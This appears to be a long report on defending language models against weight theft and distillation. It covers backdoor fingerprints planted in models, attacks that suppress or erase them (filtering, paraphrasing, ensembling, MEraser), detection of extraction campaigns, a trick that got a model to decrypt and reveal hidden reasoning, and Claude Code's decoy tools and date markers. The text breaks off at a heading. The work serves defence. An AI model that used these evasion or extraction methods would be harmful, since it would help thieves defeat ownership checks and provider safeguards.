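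With a large supply of fingerprints, an owner can also mark each recipient's copy differently and identify a leaked copy through an API, whereas reading Brown and colleagues' hidden bits requires access to the weights. To avoid being identified, recipients might pool their copies and refuse to answer any prompt on which the copies disagree. To counter this, the owner assigns each fingerprint to each copy at random, with a probability of about 24 per cent in one simulation. Any three copies then share about 1.4 per cent of the fingerprints, or 29 out of 2,048, which three conspirators can't detect by comparing answers. An innocent recipient's copy would contain only about seven of those 29, so the owner can tell it from the guilty ones. In simulations with 2,048 recipients and three conspirators, the owner almost always identified at least one conspirator once there were more than 2,048 fingerprints.

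### Invented families and forgotten facts

Two designs from 2026 don't use a fixed response. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained models on more than 300 short texts about two invented families. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of each text and measures how closely its continuation resembles the real second half. The owner then repeats the test with control texts that were never part of the fingerprint. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen family text produces a closer match than a randomly chosen control text, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

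Freshly marked models scored 100 per cent, and an unmarked Llama 2 scored 55 per cent. After fine-tuning, the marked models scored between 62 and 100 per cent, depending on the model and the data. The paper compares these figures with the match rates of older methods, but the scales differ. A match rate of 62 per cent would be overwhelming evidence, but a KinGuard score of 62 per cent is only slightly above the unmarked model's 55. An owner would need scores from many unrelated models to interpret such a score. KinGuard's score didn't fall when the researchers deleted a tenth of the characters in the prompts.

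Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ForgetMark*, did the opposite and made the model forget answers. They had GPT-4 write 500 questions, selected the 100 that the target model answered most consistently, and trained the model to stop giving those answers. A suspect model matches on a question if it gives the original answer a probability below 0.1 per cent. When the owner sees only text, it matches if its reply shares almost no wording with that answer. Freshly marked models matched on all 100 questions.

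The weakness of this design is that an innocent model might also fail to give the answer, because it doesn't know the fact, refuses to answer or replies in another language. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing questions with confident answers, and they report almost no false positives on the unrelated models they used to set the threshold. But an unmarked Llama-3-8B gave the original answers an average probability of only 38 per cent, against 66 per cent for the unmarked version of the target, Qwen2.5-7B. These averages don't show how many individual answers fell below the threshold. A fair test should include similar questions that the owner did not make the model forget. If the suspect fails those too, its failure on the forgotten questions is only weak evidence of copying.

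*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) also moves away from fixed wording, using structures of meaning to identify a model.

### Natural prompts and strange ones

Every design needs prompts odd enough that users don't set off the fingerprint by accident, but statistically close enough to natural text that a host can't filter them out (*Construction-Driven Injection*, 2026).

Filters usually measure perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. In tests by Xu, Tian and colleagues, the prompts of Instructional Fingerprinting had a perplexity of 1,048, compared with 86 for Chain and Hash and 15 for KinGuard's family stories. A host can block prompts above some limit and lose very few real customers. But some customers send computer code or long strings of characters, so a general-purpose service has to set a higher limit than one that expects only English questions.

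Natural prompts escape the filter, but a customer might ask the same question by chance, and an unrelated model might give the same answer. If the chance of an accidental match rises from 1 to 10 per cent, an unrelated model will match at least five of 20 fingerprints about 4 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to ten cuts this to about 7 in a million, but a stolen copy must then still give ten of the planted responses. Fingerprints with natural prompts can also be harder to protect from later training. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues found that English prompts with random responses faded quickly during fine-tuning, probably because the new training data resembled them. With 1,024 fingerprints and the same precautions against damage, 77 per cent survived when the responses were more plausible, compared with 9 per cent when they were random.

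An owner can use both strange and natural prompts. Strange prompts are useful against a careless thief who has put the model online with few changes, and natural prompts can be saved for a host that filters its traffic. The false-positive calculation should treat the two sets separately because their chances of an accidental match differ.

### Fine-tuning, quantisation and merging

Many thieves will alter a model for ordinary commercial reasons, such as by fine-tuning it, without trying to remove a fingerprint. Studies disagree on whether fingerprints survive fine-tuning. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models carrying three kinds of fingerprint, including Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain and Hash, and none of the fingerprints disappeared. In the KinGuard tests, fine-tuning completely removed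 both of those fingerprints from Llama 2 and Llama 3, although up to 87.5 per cent of the Instructional Fingerprinting prompts survived in Qwen2.5. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) found that fine-tuning on French conversations erased Instructional Fingerprinting from two small models and left 40 per cent of it in a larger one.

The planting method probably explains much of the difference. Fu and colleagues adjusted all of the model's weights. A technique called LoRA takes less computation because it trains only a small add-on, but *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* found that fingerprints planted this way were easier to erase. Researchers promoting a new design may also put less effort into planting the older ones they compare it with. An owner can find out how well a particular model's fingerprints survive by fine-tuning a marked copy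 on several kinds of data before release and counting how many of the planted responses remain.

A partly erased fingerprint may still be enough to identify a model. After Russinovich and colleagues fine-tuned a marked Llama-3-8B-Instruct on medical conversations, the owner needed at most 25 queries for a 99 per cent chance of two matches. In their worst case, which combined a different model, natural questions and an awkward system prompt, the owner needed 270. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its fingerprints survived fine-tuning on general instructions and medical conversations. ForgetMark faded more steadily, because further training brought back the forgotten answers. Its match rate fell to 87 per cent after 1,000 training steps and to 23 per cent after 20,000, and the version that uses only text fell to 18 per cent.

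Quantisation does little harm to backdoor fingerprints. When Russinovich and colleagues stored the weights of their marked models as 8-bit numbers, the probability of the right response fell by less than 2.5 per cent. *Prompt2Fingerprint* found that its fingerprints survived quantisation too. A quantised leak like Miqu could therefore have carried a working fingerprint.

Merging combines the weights of two models of the same design, often to blend their skills. How well a fingerprint survives depends on how much of the marked model remains. In Nasery, Hayase and colleagues' experiments with simple averaging, 61 per cent of the fingerprints survived an equal merge with an unmarked relative, but only about 11 per cent survived when the marked model supplied a fifth of the mixture. In the ForgetMark paper's tests at equal shares, all 100 of ForgetMark's questions still matched, while the Chain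 and Hash fingerprint had disappeared. KinGuard's score stayed near 100 per cent at every ratio tested. A thief who keeps very little of the stolen model may also lose much of its useful ability.

### Hosts that try to hide the fingerprint

Fingerprints do much worse against a host that expects them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten designs against a host that has the weights and knows the general method, but not the secret prompts. The attacks stopped every fingerprint in eight designs, 94 per cent in a ninth and 65 per cent in the tenth, although the abstract describes all ten as completely bypassed. The attacks usually reduced the model's performance on ordinary tasks by less than a tenth.

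Three designs used gibberish prompts produced by an optimisation program. A filter for strange prompts let the host block nearly all of these with practically no effect on real customers.

Other attacks altered the model's replies. A model that has memorised a response usually gives it an abnormally high probability, so a host can recognise such responses and suppress them. If the owner accepts a match only when the reply begins with the exact response, a small change defeats the test. Accepting the key word anywhere in the reply makes the fingerprint harder to hide, but also makes an unrelated model more likely to match by chance. Owners should therefore measure the false-positive rate with the same matching rule they will use on the suspect model. Training the fingerprint less firmly would make it less conspicuous, but ordinary fine-tuning would then erase it more easily.

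In the design that held up best, the owner trains the model to watermark its answers to questions on a chosen subject, such as health, so no single response reveals the fingerprint. After the attack, 35 per cent of answers still passed a test that only 1 per cent of unmarked answers should pass. The paper counts this as a 65 per cent success for the attacker, but an owner who collected 100 answers would still have overwhelming evidence, provided the 1 per cent figure was right. Other designs with many fingerprints are similarly hard to defeat, because a host has to suppress nearly all of them to keep the number of matches below the owner's threshold.

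A host can also rewrite all the text going into or out of the model. When Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase each question before it reached the marked model, the fingerprint's strength fell from 99 to 79 per cent. Paraphrasing the answers left two matches out of ten, which just met their threshold of two but fell short of the stricter threshold of three. Running every reply through a second model is also expensive, and a thief who already has access to a good enough model may have little reason to steal another.

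Fu and colleagues studied hosts that combine the stolen model with two others. Since the other models weren't trained to give the secret response, the combination tends not to give it. One version of this attack suppressed every fingerprint, and the other suppressed between 78 and 100 per cent on average, depending on the design. The combined models generally did as well on ordinary tests as the marked model alone, or better. However, all the models had 7 or 8 billion weights. Somebody who has stolen a much more capable model would have trouble finding others to combine it with that didn't make its performance worse.

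Deliberate erasure changes the model's weights instead of its replies. *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removed three kinds of fingerprint from three models by training them further on fewer than 1,000 examples. The match rate fell from 100 per cent to zero in all nine cases. For two of the three designs, the models predicted ordinary text better after the erasure than before. Models marked with the third, Instructional Fingerprinting, became worse at it. Llama 2's perplexity, for example, rose from 4.8 to 7.3. Fu and colleagues found that the method needed different settings for each type of fingerprint, which would make it harder to use for a thief who didn't know which type the owner had planted.

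Keeping some fingerprint prompts unused gives partial protection against leaks. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tested what happens if half of the fingerprints leak and the thief trains the model to stop responding to them. The leaked fingerprints eventually stopped working completely, but the training did not reliably weaken the others. An owner who has already tested one version of a suspect model should therefore use fresh prompts on the next version.

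These experiments mostly used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and Nasery, Contente and colleagues did not test models that reason at length or use tools. Even so, if a host has a motive to hide the fingerprint, a negative result is weak evidence of innocence. The attacks don't weaken a positive result, because none of them makes an unrelated model produce the right responses.

### Why a distilled student usually lacks the fingerprint

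A copy of the weights contains the association between the secret prompt and its response, but a student trained on the model's ordinary answers does not learn it, because the student's developer has no reason to send the secret prompts and so never collects the responses. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, four marked models each wrote 2,000 short texts without any instruction, and the secret response appeared once in total. That text would not have taught a student much, because it lacked the secret prompt. The paper treats whether a model was fine-tuned from another and whether it was distilled from another as separate questions, and its method addresses only the first.

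This argument is based on how the fingerprints work. None of the experiments described here trained a student on a marked teacher's ordinary answers and then tested it for the fingerprint. A fingerprint could still reach a student if the distiller, while collecting millions of answers, happened to ask some of the natural-language questions. It could also come from a stolen copy of the weights, if a developer started from one and continued training it on the teacher's answers.

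Designs that alter word choice across whole answers are more likely to pass their mark on to a distilled model. The health-related pattern described above was meant to appear only in text about health, but about 35 per cent of the texts that Nasery, Contente and colleagues generated from single common words also passed the 1 per cent test for it. A distiller could therefore collect text carrying the pattern without asking about health.

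## Recognising extraction campaigns in API traffic

A distilled student usually lacks its teacher's backdoor fingerprint, so a provider needs other evidence of distillation. The earliest comes from its own servers. A distiller has to request many examples of a skill to copy it, and the provider can look for signs of this in the requests and the accounts that send them. This doesn't require access to the suspect model, which may not exist yet, and the provider may be able to close the accounts before the distiller has collected enough examples.

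### Four kinds of signal

CNAS divides these signs into prompt, identity, network and behavioural signals. Prompt signals come from the text of requests and replies, for instance when a customer asks for reasoning traces or grades. Honest customers also ask for these, but a few prompts are hard to explain as honest use. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese company MiniMax sent Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, instructions meant to make it pose as a MiniMax product. A distiller might well do this, because a student model trained on replies that mention Claude may later introduce itself as Claude.

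Identity signals concern the account, including its email address, payment card and age, and whether several people share its key. Network signals concern the connection. For instance, a customer registered in Ohio might send requests from a data centre in Singapore. Behavioural signals emerge over time and include the number of requests, many accounts using the same template, and a sudden move to a new model on the day of its release.

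In their September 2026 advisory, the three US agencies recommend watching for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company. Subscriptions have a flat monthly price, so buying many and using each to its limit costs much less than paying per request. The agencies say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A new account that reaches its limit on the first day may be a replacement for one the provider has just banned. All three indicators also fit a programmer who leaves an AI agent working overnight, so they justify reviewing an account more than closing it.

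### From image classifiers to language models

Academic work on detecting extraction began with much simpler models. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) protected image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as types of road sign. For each new picture a customer sent, the detector measured the distance to the most similar earlier picture in the same category. With ordinary pictures, these distances roughly followed a bell curve. Attackers at the time often made artificial pictures by altering earlier ones by a fixed amount, which distorted the curve. The detector raised an alarm when a standard statistical test showed that the distances fitted a bell curve too poorly. In the researchers' tests, it caught every extraction attack known at the time, with no false alarms.

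This approach doesn't carry over easily to language models. PRADA examined each customer separately and needed a fair number of queries from each, but a distiller with thousands of accounts may send only a few from each. Legitimate traffic is also very repetitive, because a company that builds a product on a language model usually sends the same long instruction with every user's question.

A provider therefore has to compare accounts with one another. It can turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then look for tight clusters. One account that sends 50,000 variations on a template is probably running a product. If 500 accounts with different names and payment cards send 100 variations each, an innocent explanation is much harder to find. Anthropic has built classifiers for distillation patterns, including prompts that draw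 out reasoning, and separate tools that look for coordinated accounts. Its February 2026 post gives no detection or false-positive rates, so outsiders can't judge how well they work.

### What proxies and transfer stations hide

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A grey market gets round this with transfer stations, which are proxies that resell access to US models and hide who is asking. The customer sends a request to the station, which forwards it from one of its own accounts and passes back the reply.

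CNAS found that much of this trade is conducted openly. Two free programs, One-API and New-API, manage the keys and billing, and rented servers, especially in Hong Kong and Singapore, relay the traffic. Shops on the Chinese sites Xianyu and Taobao sell access, and the largest reseller of Claude had made more than 50,000 sales. One station, CloseAI, lists banned accounts as an ordinary business expense.

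A station can hide its customers' identities by using accounts that it has bought or opened with false papers. Lawfare reports that when fake documents fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the checks in person. Stations hide network addresses by relaying traffic through cloud servers and home connections that honest customers also use, and operators replace blocked addresses faster than anyone can update a blacklist. They also mix one customer's distillation with another's translation and coding, so that the distillation is harder to spot in the pattern of requests. Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters" and found one that was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. According to Just Security, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

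The station can't hide the prompts, because the model has to read them to answer. Prompts are therefore the most dependable of the four signals, although a distiller can reword them. A provider can also hide markers in its own client software to make relayed requests easier to recognise.

A provider that finds a transfer station has not necessarily found a distiller. Lawfare lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the customers. All of them are getting round the provider's access rules, but most are probably not training a model.

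Legitimate intermediaries also make detection harder. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, runs Claude for its own customers and promises not to share their prompts and replies with Anthropic, which may therefore see little of a campaign that goes through AWS. AWS can see the traffic, but it has less reason to look for distillers because its business doesn't depend on any one model staying ahead. CNAS also describes routers such as OpenRouter, which send each request to whichever host offers the best price or performance. The host may see only the router's account, and the router has no obligation to identify the customer behind a request. A distiller can also run free routing software such as LiteLLM on its own machines, so that an investigator has no outside routing company to ask.

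| Party | What it can see | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, through its own API | All four kinds of signal | The real customer behind a proxy, and the parts of a campaign that run on other services |
| Provider, when a cloud host runs its model | Possibly nothing about individual requests | Most of the campaign |
| Cloud host | All four kinds of signal for the models it runs | The same customer's requests elsewhere; its privacy promises may also limit what it can examine |
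| Commercial router | Its customer's account and connection, and the requests it forwards to every host | Requests that the customer sends by another route |
| Transfer station | Its customers' prompts and connections, if it forwards the requests itself | Most of the activity, if it only resells login details |

### Anthropic's case against three laboratories

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The average was about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could reach that total in a few weeks, so a simple limit on each account would probably have missed many of the fraudulent ones.

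DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges. It used some prompts to try to draw out Claude's reasoning, some to get grades, and others to get harmless versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. The prompts about politics suggest a developer that has to satisfy Chinese censors, though they don't show which one. The accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, as if a program were dividing the work among them. Anthropic traced them to particular DeepSeek researchers through request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each prompt.

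Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models. The exchanges focused on coding, data analysis, the use of software tools and computer vision. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes, which made the traffic harder to recognise as one campaign. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

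MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, about four-fifths of the total, mostly on coding and tool use. Anthropic identified the company from metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's published product plans. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Someone collecting training data would want the best available teacher, but ordinary users also switch quickly to a better model, so the switch is weaker evidence of distillation than the repetitive prompts and coordinated accounts.

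Tracing an account to a researcher is good evidence of who used it, but weaker evidence that the employer organised the activity. An employee in China who only wanted help with some code would also need a fraudulent account. Coordination among many accounts makes private use less likely. Anthropic also says that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. But its post describes the metadata without reproducing any of it, so outsiders must take the attributions largely on trust.

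The size of a campaign also affects what it could have achieved. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to fine-tune its reasoning model R1. A third of the extracted total would be about 8 to 21 times that amount, although CNAS describes the difference as orders of magnitude. The three laboratories also did not take equal shares. DeepSeek made only about 1 per cent of the exchanges. If they were of average length, it collected between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. MiniMax collected enough to make a much larger difference.

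### The traffic linked to Alibaba

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote to US senators about a larger campaign. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter blamed Alibaba's Qwen laboratory for nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

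Anthropic published its own account on 10 September, in the illicit distillation chapter of *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). By then its figure was much higher. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, the company attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added. The campaign may have grown in July, or Anthropic may have linked more of the earlier traffic to it.

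At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The average account sent roughly 850 requests a day, more than the average account in the February case sent in total. Volume limits would be much more likely to catch accounts like these.

### OpenAI's July campaign

OpenAI faced almost the opposite pattern in July 2026, with thousands of accounts that sent very few requests each. The operators wanted its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI can give a customer's software an encrypted copy of this reasoning to send back with the next message, so the model can continue where it stopped. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out, so they didn't have to break the encryption.

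OpenAI traced the first activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 such prompts from about 4,000 users, an average of about four each over the two days. By 28 July, when the company says it had fully stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had risen to about 15,000. The volume from each account was unremarkable, but almost no ordinary customer would paste encrypted reasoning into a new conversation and ask for a transcript. A security researcher might, and outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August.

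OpenAI linked only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it wasn't clear whether all the activity was related. Unrelated users could have learned the same trick from one another, so it would be wrong to say that Moonshot controlled 15,000 accounts. OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding further details for security reasons. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes the activity only as "consistent with adversarial distillation", which leaves its purpose uncertain.

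OpenAI banned the accounts, fixed the flaw and tightened its checks on new accounts. Fixing the flaw probably mattered most, since it also stopped anyone who came back under a new name. A provider can't similarly block prompts that merely ask for good data analysis, because its paying customers want good analysis too.

### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Few requests are as distinctive as those in the OpenAI case, and distillers are rare among a large provider's customers. Suppose 5,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are distilling, and its detector flags 95 per cent of the distillers and 0.5 per cent of everyone else. It will catch 4,750 distillers and miss 250, but it will also wrongly flag 49,975 of the other 9,995,000 accounts. Only about 9 per cent of the 54,725 flagged accounts will be distilling.

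A provider that banned every flagged account would lose more than ten innocent customers for each distiller it stopped. Checking the flagged accounts by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one reviewer about 9,100 hours, or around five years. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05 per cent would still leave about 5,000 false alarms, slightly more than the number of distillers caught.

Linking accounts into campaigns helps, because distillers' accounts tend to belong together. Suppose the provider can sort all its accounts into groups of 50, using shared cards, matching prompt templates or synchronised timing. It then has 200,000 groups. For simplicity, assume that the distillers fill 100 of them and that the rest are entirely innocent. The provider investigates a group if the detector has flagged at least five of its members. If false alarms are independent, the formula for accidental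 fingerprint matches gives the probability that an innocent group reaches five:

P = Σ C(50, i) × 0.005^i × 0.995^(50 − i), for i from 5 to 50,

or about 5.5 in a million. Among 199,900 innocent groups, the provider should expect about one false alarm. It will almost certainly catch all 100 groups of distillers, since on average the detector flags 47 or 48 of the 50 accounts in each.

In real traffic, false alarms are correlated. A university class may have 50 students working on the same reasoning exercise, and a company may use 50 accounts to grade its customer-service transcripts. The similarities that link these accounts could also make the detector flag them. If the detector wrongly flags one innocent group in 1,000 for this reason, there will be about 200 more false alarms, and only a third of the flagged groups will be distillers. That share is still much higher than 9 per cent, and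 a team can investigate 300 groups properly, for example by asking a university to confirm that a class exists.

Distillers can make linking harder by giving every account its own card and address, as a well-run transfer station would, so the provider has to rely more on similarities between prompts. The provider might respond to a weak alarm by requesting identification or lowering the account's limit, and ban the account only on strong evidence. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Those checks also inconvenience honest students and small companies.

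### Sharing signals between companies

A distiller can stay below every company's threshold by spreading requests over several services. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies do this deliberately, and that their software automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. Companies could catch the switch by sharing signals. If one provider bans 2,000 accounts at noon and another sees similar prompts from 2,000 new accounts an hour later, the two events together are much more suspicious than either alone.

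Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud hosts and the authorities, and OpenAI shared information about the July campaign with groups including the Frontier Model Forum. As of June 2026, Elon Musk's xAI was not a member of the forum. CNAS wants xAI to join, and wants the forum to admit routers such as OpenRouter for information sharing because they can see which customer is behind a request.

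US law makes companies cautious about sharing information. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting a provider's own rights or property, but it is unclear how far this covers sharing across an industry. Companies that exchange information with competitors also worry about antitrust law. CNAS asks the US government to confirm that companies may share account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts. It cites official guidance from 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns.

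Sharing hashes would let companies compare prompts without revealing the text. Technology firms already share hashes to find copies of terrorist material. But an ordinary hash would match only identical prompts. Companies could catch variations by removing names and numbers before hashing, or by using a hash that gives similar results for similar texts. This second type of hash also reveals more about what the customer wrote.

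Sharing signals between companies can spread mistakes. If companies automatically block every account on a common list, one false alarm could cut an innocent developer off from all the leading models. Sharing could also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a company that flags a customer on another company's tip has not confirmed the suspicion independently. Each company should therefore record what it had observed before it received the tip.

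### What traffic cannot prove about training

Even with complete logs, an investigator can't be sure the answers were used to train a particular model, because some of the traffic may have had another purpose. NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development as well as for distillation. Its programmers' work could look much like an attempt to extract coding skills, and Anthropic's published total doesn't separate the two.

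A developer may also throw away many of the answers it collects, or use them in a different model from the one investigators suspect. Release dates can rule out some claims. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. Both came out in the second half of 2025, months after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3, so answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could only have gone into later versions.

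Measuring how much the answers helped is harder still. CNAS explains that researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it. They don't have the developer's original model or private training data, and each provider holds only part of the extracted text. Even if they had all of these, the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Good records can make a later test of the suspect model much stronger, and Chen and Du's method depends on them. A provider that detects a campaign should preserve the exact prompts and replies, with their dates and the model version, before it would normally delete them. It may need legal advice first, since it may have promised customers to delete their data.

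## Giving suspected distillers decoys and altered answers

If a provider bans a distiller's account, the distiller may be using another within hours. The provider can instead keep answering and secretly change something in the exchange. The change might help trace who is really asking, mark the text so that the provider can later recognise a student model trained on it, or make the text less useful for training.

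Marking answers can conflict with making them bad training data. A mark works only if the student model learns from the marked text, but answers that teach badly may lead the distiller to discard the whole collection. Unmarked answers that teach badly also give the provider no evidence against anyone.

The best-documented examples come from Claude Code, because outsiders found two such measures in it in 2026.

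### Decoy tools in Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's readable source code along with the program. Programmers who copied the code before the company withdrew it found an anti-distillation setting. When this setting was on, the program sent Anthropic's servers a request to add fake tools to the system prompt.

Claude Code works by calling tools, such as one that opens a file or one that runs a command. The model can only call a tool if the request includes a definition giving the tool's name, its purpose and the information it needs. If some of these definitions are fake, anyone recording the traffic to train a student model would record those too. The student might then try to use tools that don't exist, which would make it worse at the work the distiller wanted to copy.

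Fake tools could also serve as canaries. If each account received a fake tool with its own random name, and a suspect model later tried to call one of these tools, the name would identify the account that had collected the data. It is unknown whether Anthropic did this, because the leaked code ran on customers' machines and contained only the request for fake tools. It didn't show which tools the servers generated, whether the names differed between accounts, or whether the servers added any. Anthropic could also turn the measure on and off remotely, so the leak proves that the company built the measure but not that it was widely used.

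Another measure in the code replaced the text Claude wrote between tool calls with a summary. The server attached a cryptographic signature that let it restore the original text later, but anyone recording the traffic would get only the summary. In the leaked version, this applied only to Anthropic's own staff.

### Markers hidden in the date

On 30 June, a web developer who writes as Thereallo described a way Claude Code could trace requests (*Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, 2026). According to Thereallo, the program told the model the date in a sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." It could change two details of this sentence without the customer noticing.

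If the computer used the Shanghai or Urumqi time zone, the program replaced the hyphens in the date with slashes. It also chose among four nearly identical apostrophes, depending on the server address the customer had set. One apostrophe meant that the address was on a list of domains, another that it contained the name of a Chinese AI laboratory such as DeepSeek, a third that both were true, and the ordinary apostrophe that neither was. The eight combinations of apostrophe and date format recorded the answers to three yes-or-no questions.

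The domain list included Chinese companies such as Baidu, many resellers of Claude, and every address ending in ".cn". The program stored the lists in scrambled form, so a casual search of its files would not have found them.

The markers appeared only if the customer had replaced Anthropic's address with another one. Somebody in Shanghai who connected directly to Anthropic would have sent an ordinary date. This condition suited the search for transfer stations. The program added the marker to the prompt on the customer's own computer, so a station would forward it with the rest of the text.

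Thereallo found the markers in a copy of the program that carried Anthropic's digital signature, so their existence was not in doubt. But the developer could only infer that Anthropic's servers read them and that the company was looking for resellers and distillers. An Anthropic engineer, Thariq Shihipar, soon confirmed the purpose, saying that the company had added the code in March as an "experiment" against unauthorised resellers and distillation (Belanger, 2026, *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance*). He said that Anthropic had since developed stronger measures and had been meaning to remove the code, which it did in early July. Neither Thereallo nor Belanger reports how many requests carried a marker or whether Anthropic banned anybody because of one.

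A marked request that reached Anthropic would have been good evidence of relaying, because the program sent it to the other server first, but much weaker evidence of distillation. Companies often send their employees' requests through an internal gateway, and researchers use proxies to study how a program behaves. A foreign company's Shanghai office could have triggered the slashes this way, as could a Chinese student in Boston who used a proxy and had never changed their laptop's time zone. A customer's location affects whether they may use Claude, but it reveals very little about what they do with the answers.

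Thereallo argued that a serious adversary could easily avoid the markers, so they would mostly catch "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". Thereallo did not call the feature malicious, but objected that customers let Claude Code read their files and run commands, so they need to know what else it does, and that a hidden signal makes Anthropic's other privacy promises harder to believe. Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented field. The best argument for hiding it is that a transfer station could have deleted a documented field more easily.

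The discovery also had a commercial cost. On 3 July Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code at work, and Belanger reports that its memo cited "back-door risks". The ban may also have been a response to Anthropic accusing Alibaba of distillation the month before.

### Antidistillation sampling

Changing the answers themselves is harder without harming customers, because the student model learns from the same text that customers read. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers.

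Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed choosing the teacher's words so that they are still likely to be right but are bad for a student to learn from. The provider needs a proxy student, a model that stands in for the distiller's unknown one. Before the teacher writes each token, the method estimates how much the proxy's performance would suffer if it trained on each candidate. Training on a token moves the proxy's weights in a particular direction, and a token counts as harmful if moving in that direction also increases the proxy's errors on a set of test problems. With ordinary sampling, the teacher then picks token x with a probability proportional to

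p(x) × exp(λΔ(x)),

where p(x) is the teacher's normal probability for the token, Δ(x) is the estimated harm to the proxy, and λ controls the strength of the effect. If λ is zero, the teacher answers normally.

Suppose the teacher would normally choose between two words with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and the less likely word is more harmful to a student trained on it. If λΔ is 0.7 for that word and zero for the other, its weight doubles from 0.4 to about 0.8. Its probability rises to about 57 per cent, making it the more likely choice. Repeating this over hundreds of tokens can make the text less useful for training a student, but it can also lead the teacher to a wrong answer.

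*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The teacher was a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. The paper also introduces TraceGuard, a rival method that removes sentences from the teacher's reasoning.

| What the student trained on | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Student's accuracy (%) |
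|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reasoning | 66.9 | 20.9 |
| Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.08 | 60.0 | 16.2 |
| Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.10 | 53.7 | 15.5 |
| Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.13 | 46.9 | 14.3 |
| TraceGuard, up to 10 sentences removed | 66.9 | 18.2 |
| TraceGuard, up to 20 sentences removed | 66.9 | 16.9 |
| TraceGuard, up to 50 sentences removed | 66.9 | 15.8 |

Even at its weakest setting, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy more than the student's, by 6.9 percentage points against 4.7. At the strongest setting, the student lost 6.6 points and the teacher lost 20, which means an honest customer would get one more wrong answer in every five problems. The student lost a larger share of its accuracy, about a third, because it started with a much lower score.

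The altered text can also look strange. One example in the paper contains the phrase "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber", which would alert both customers and distillers. Yash Savani, who led the work on antidistillation sampling, also co-wrote the TraceGuard paper, so these criticisms don't come only from rivals.

### TraceGuard

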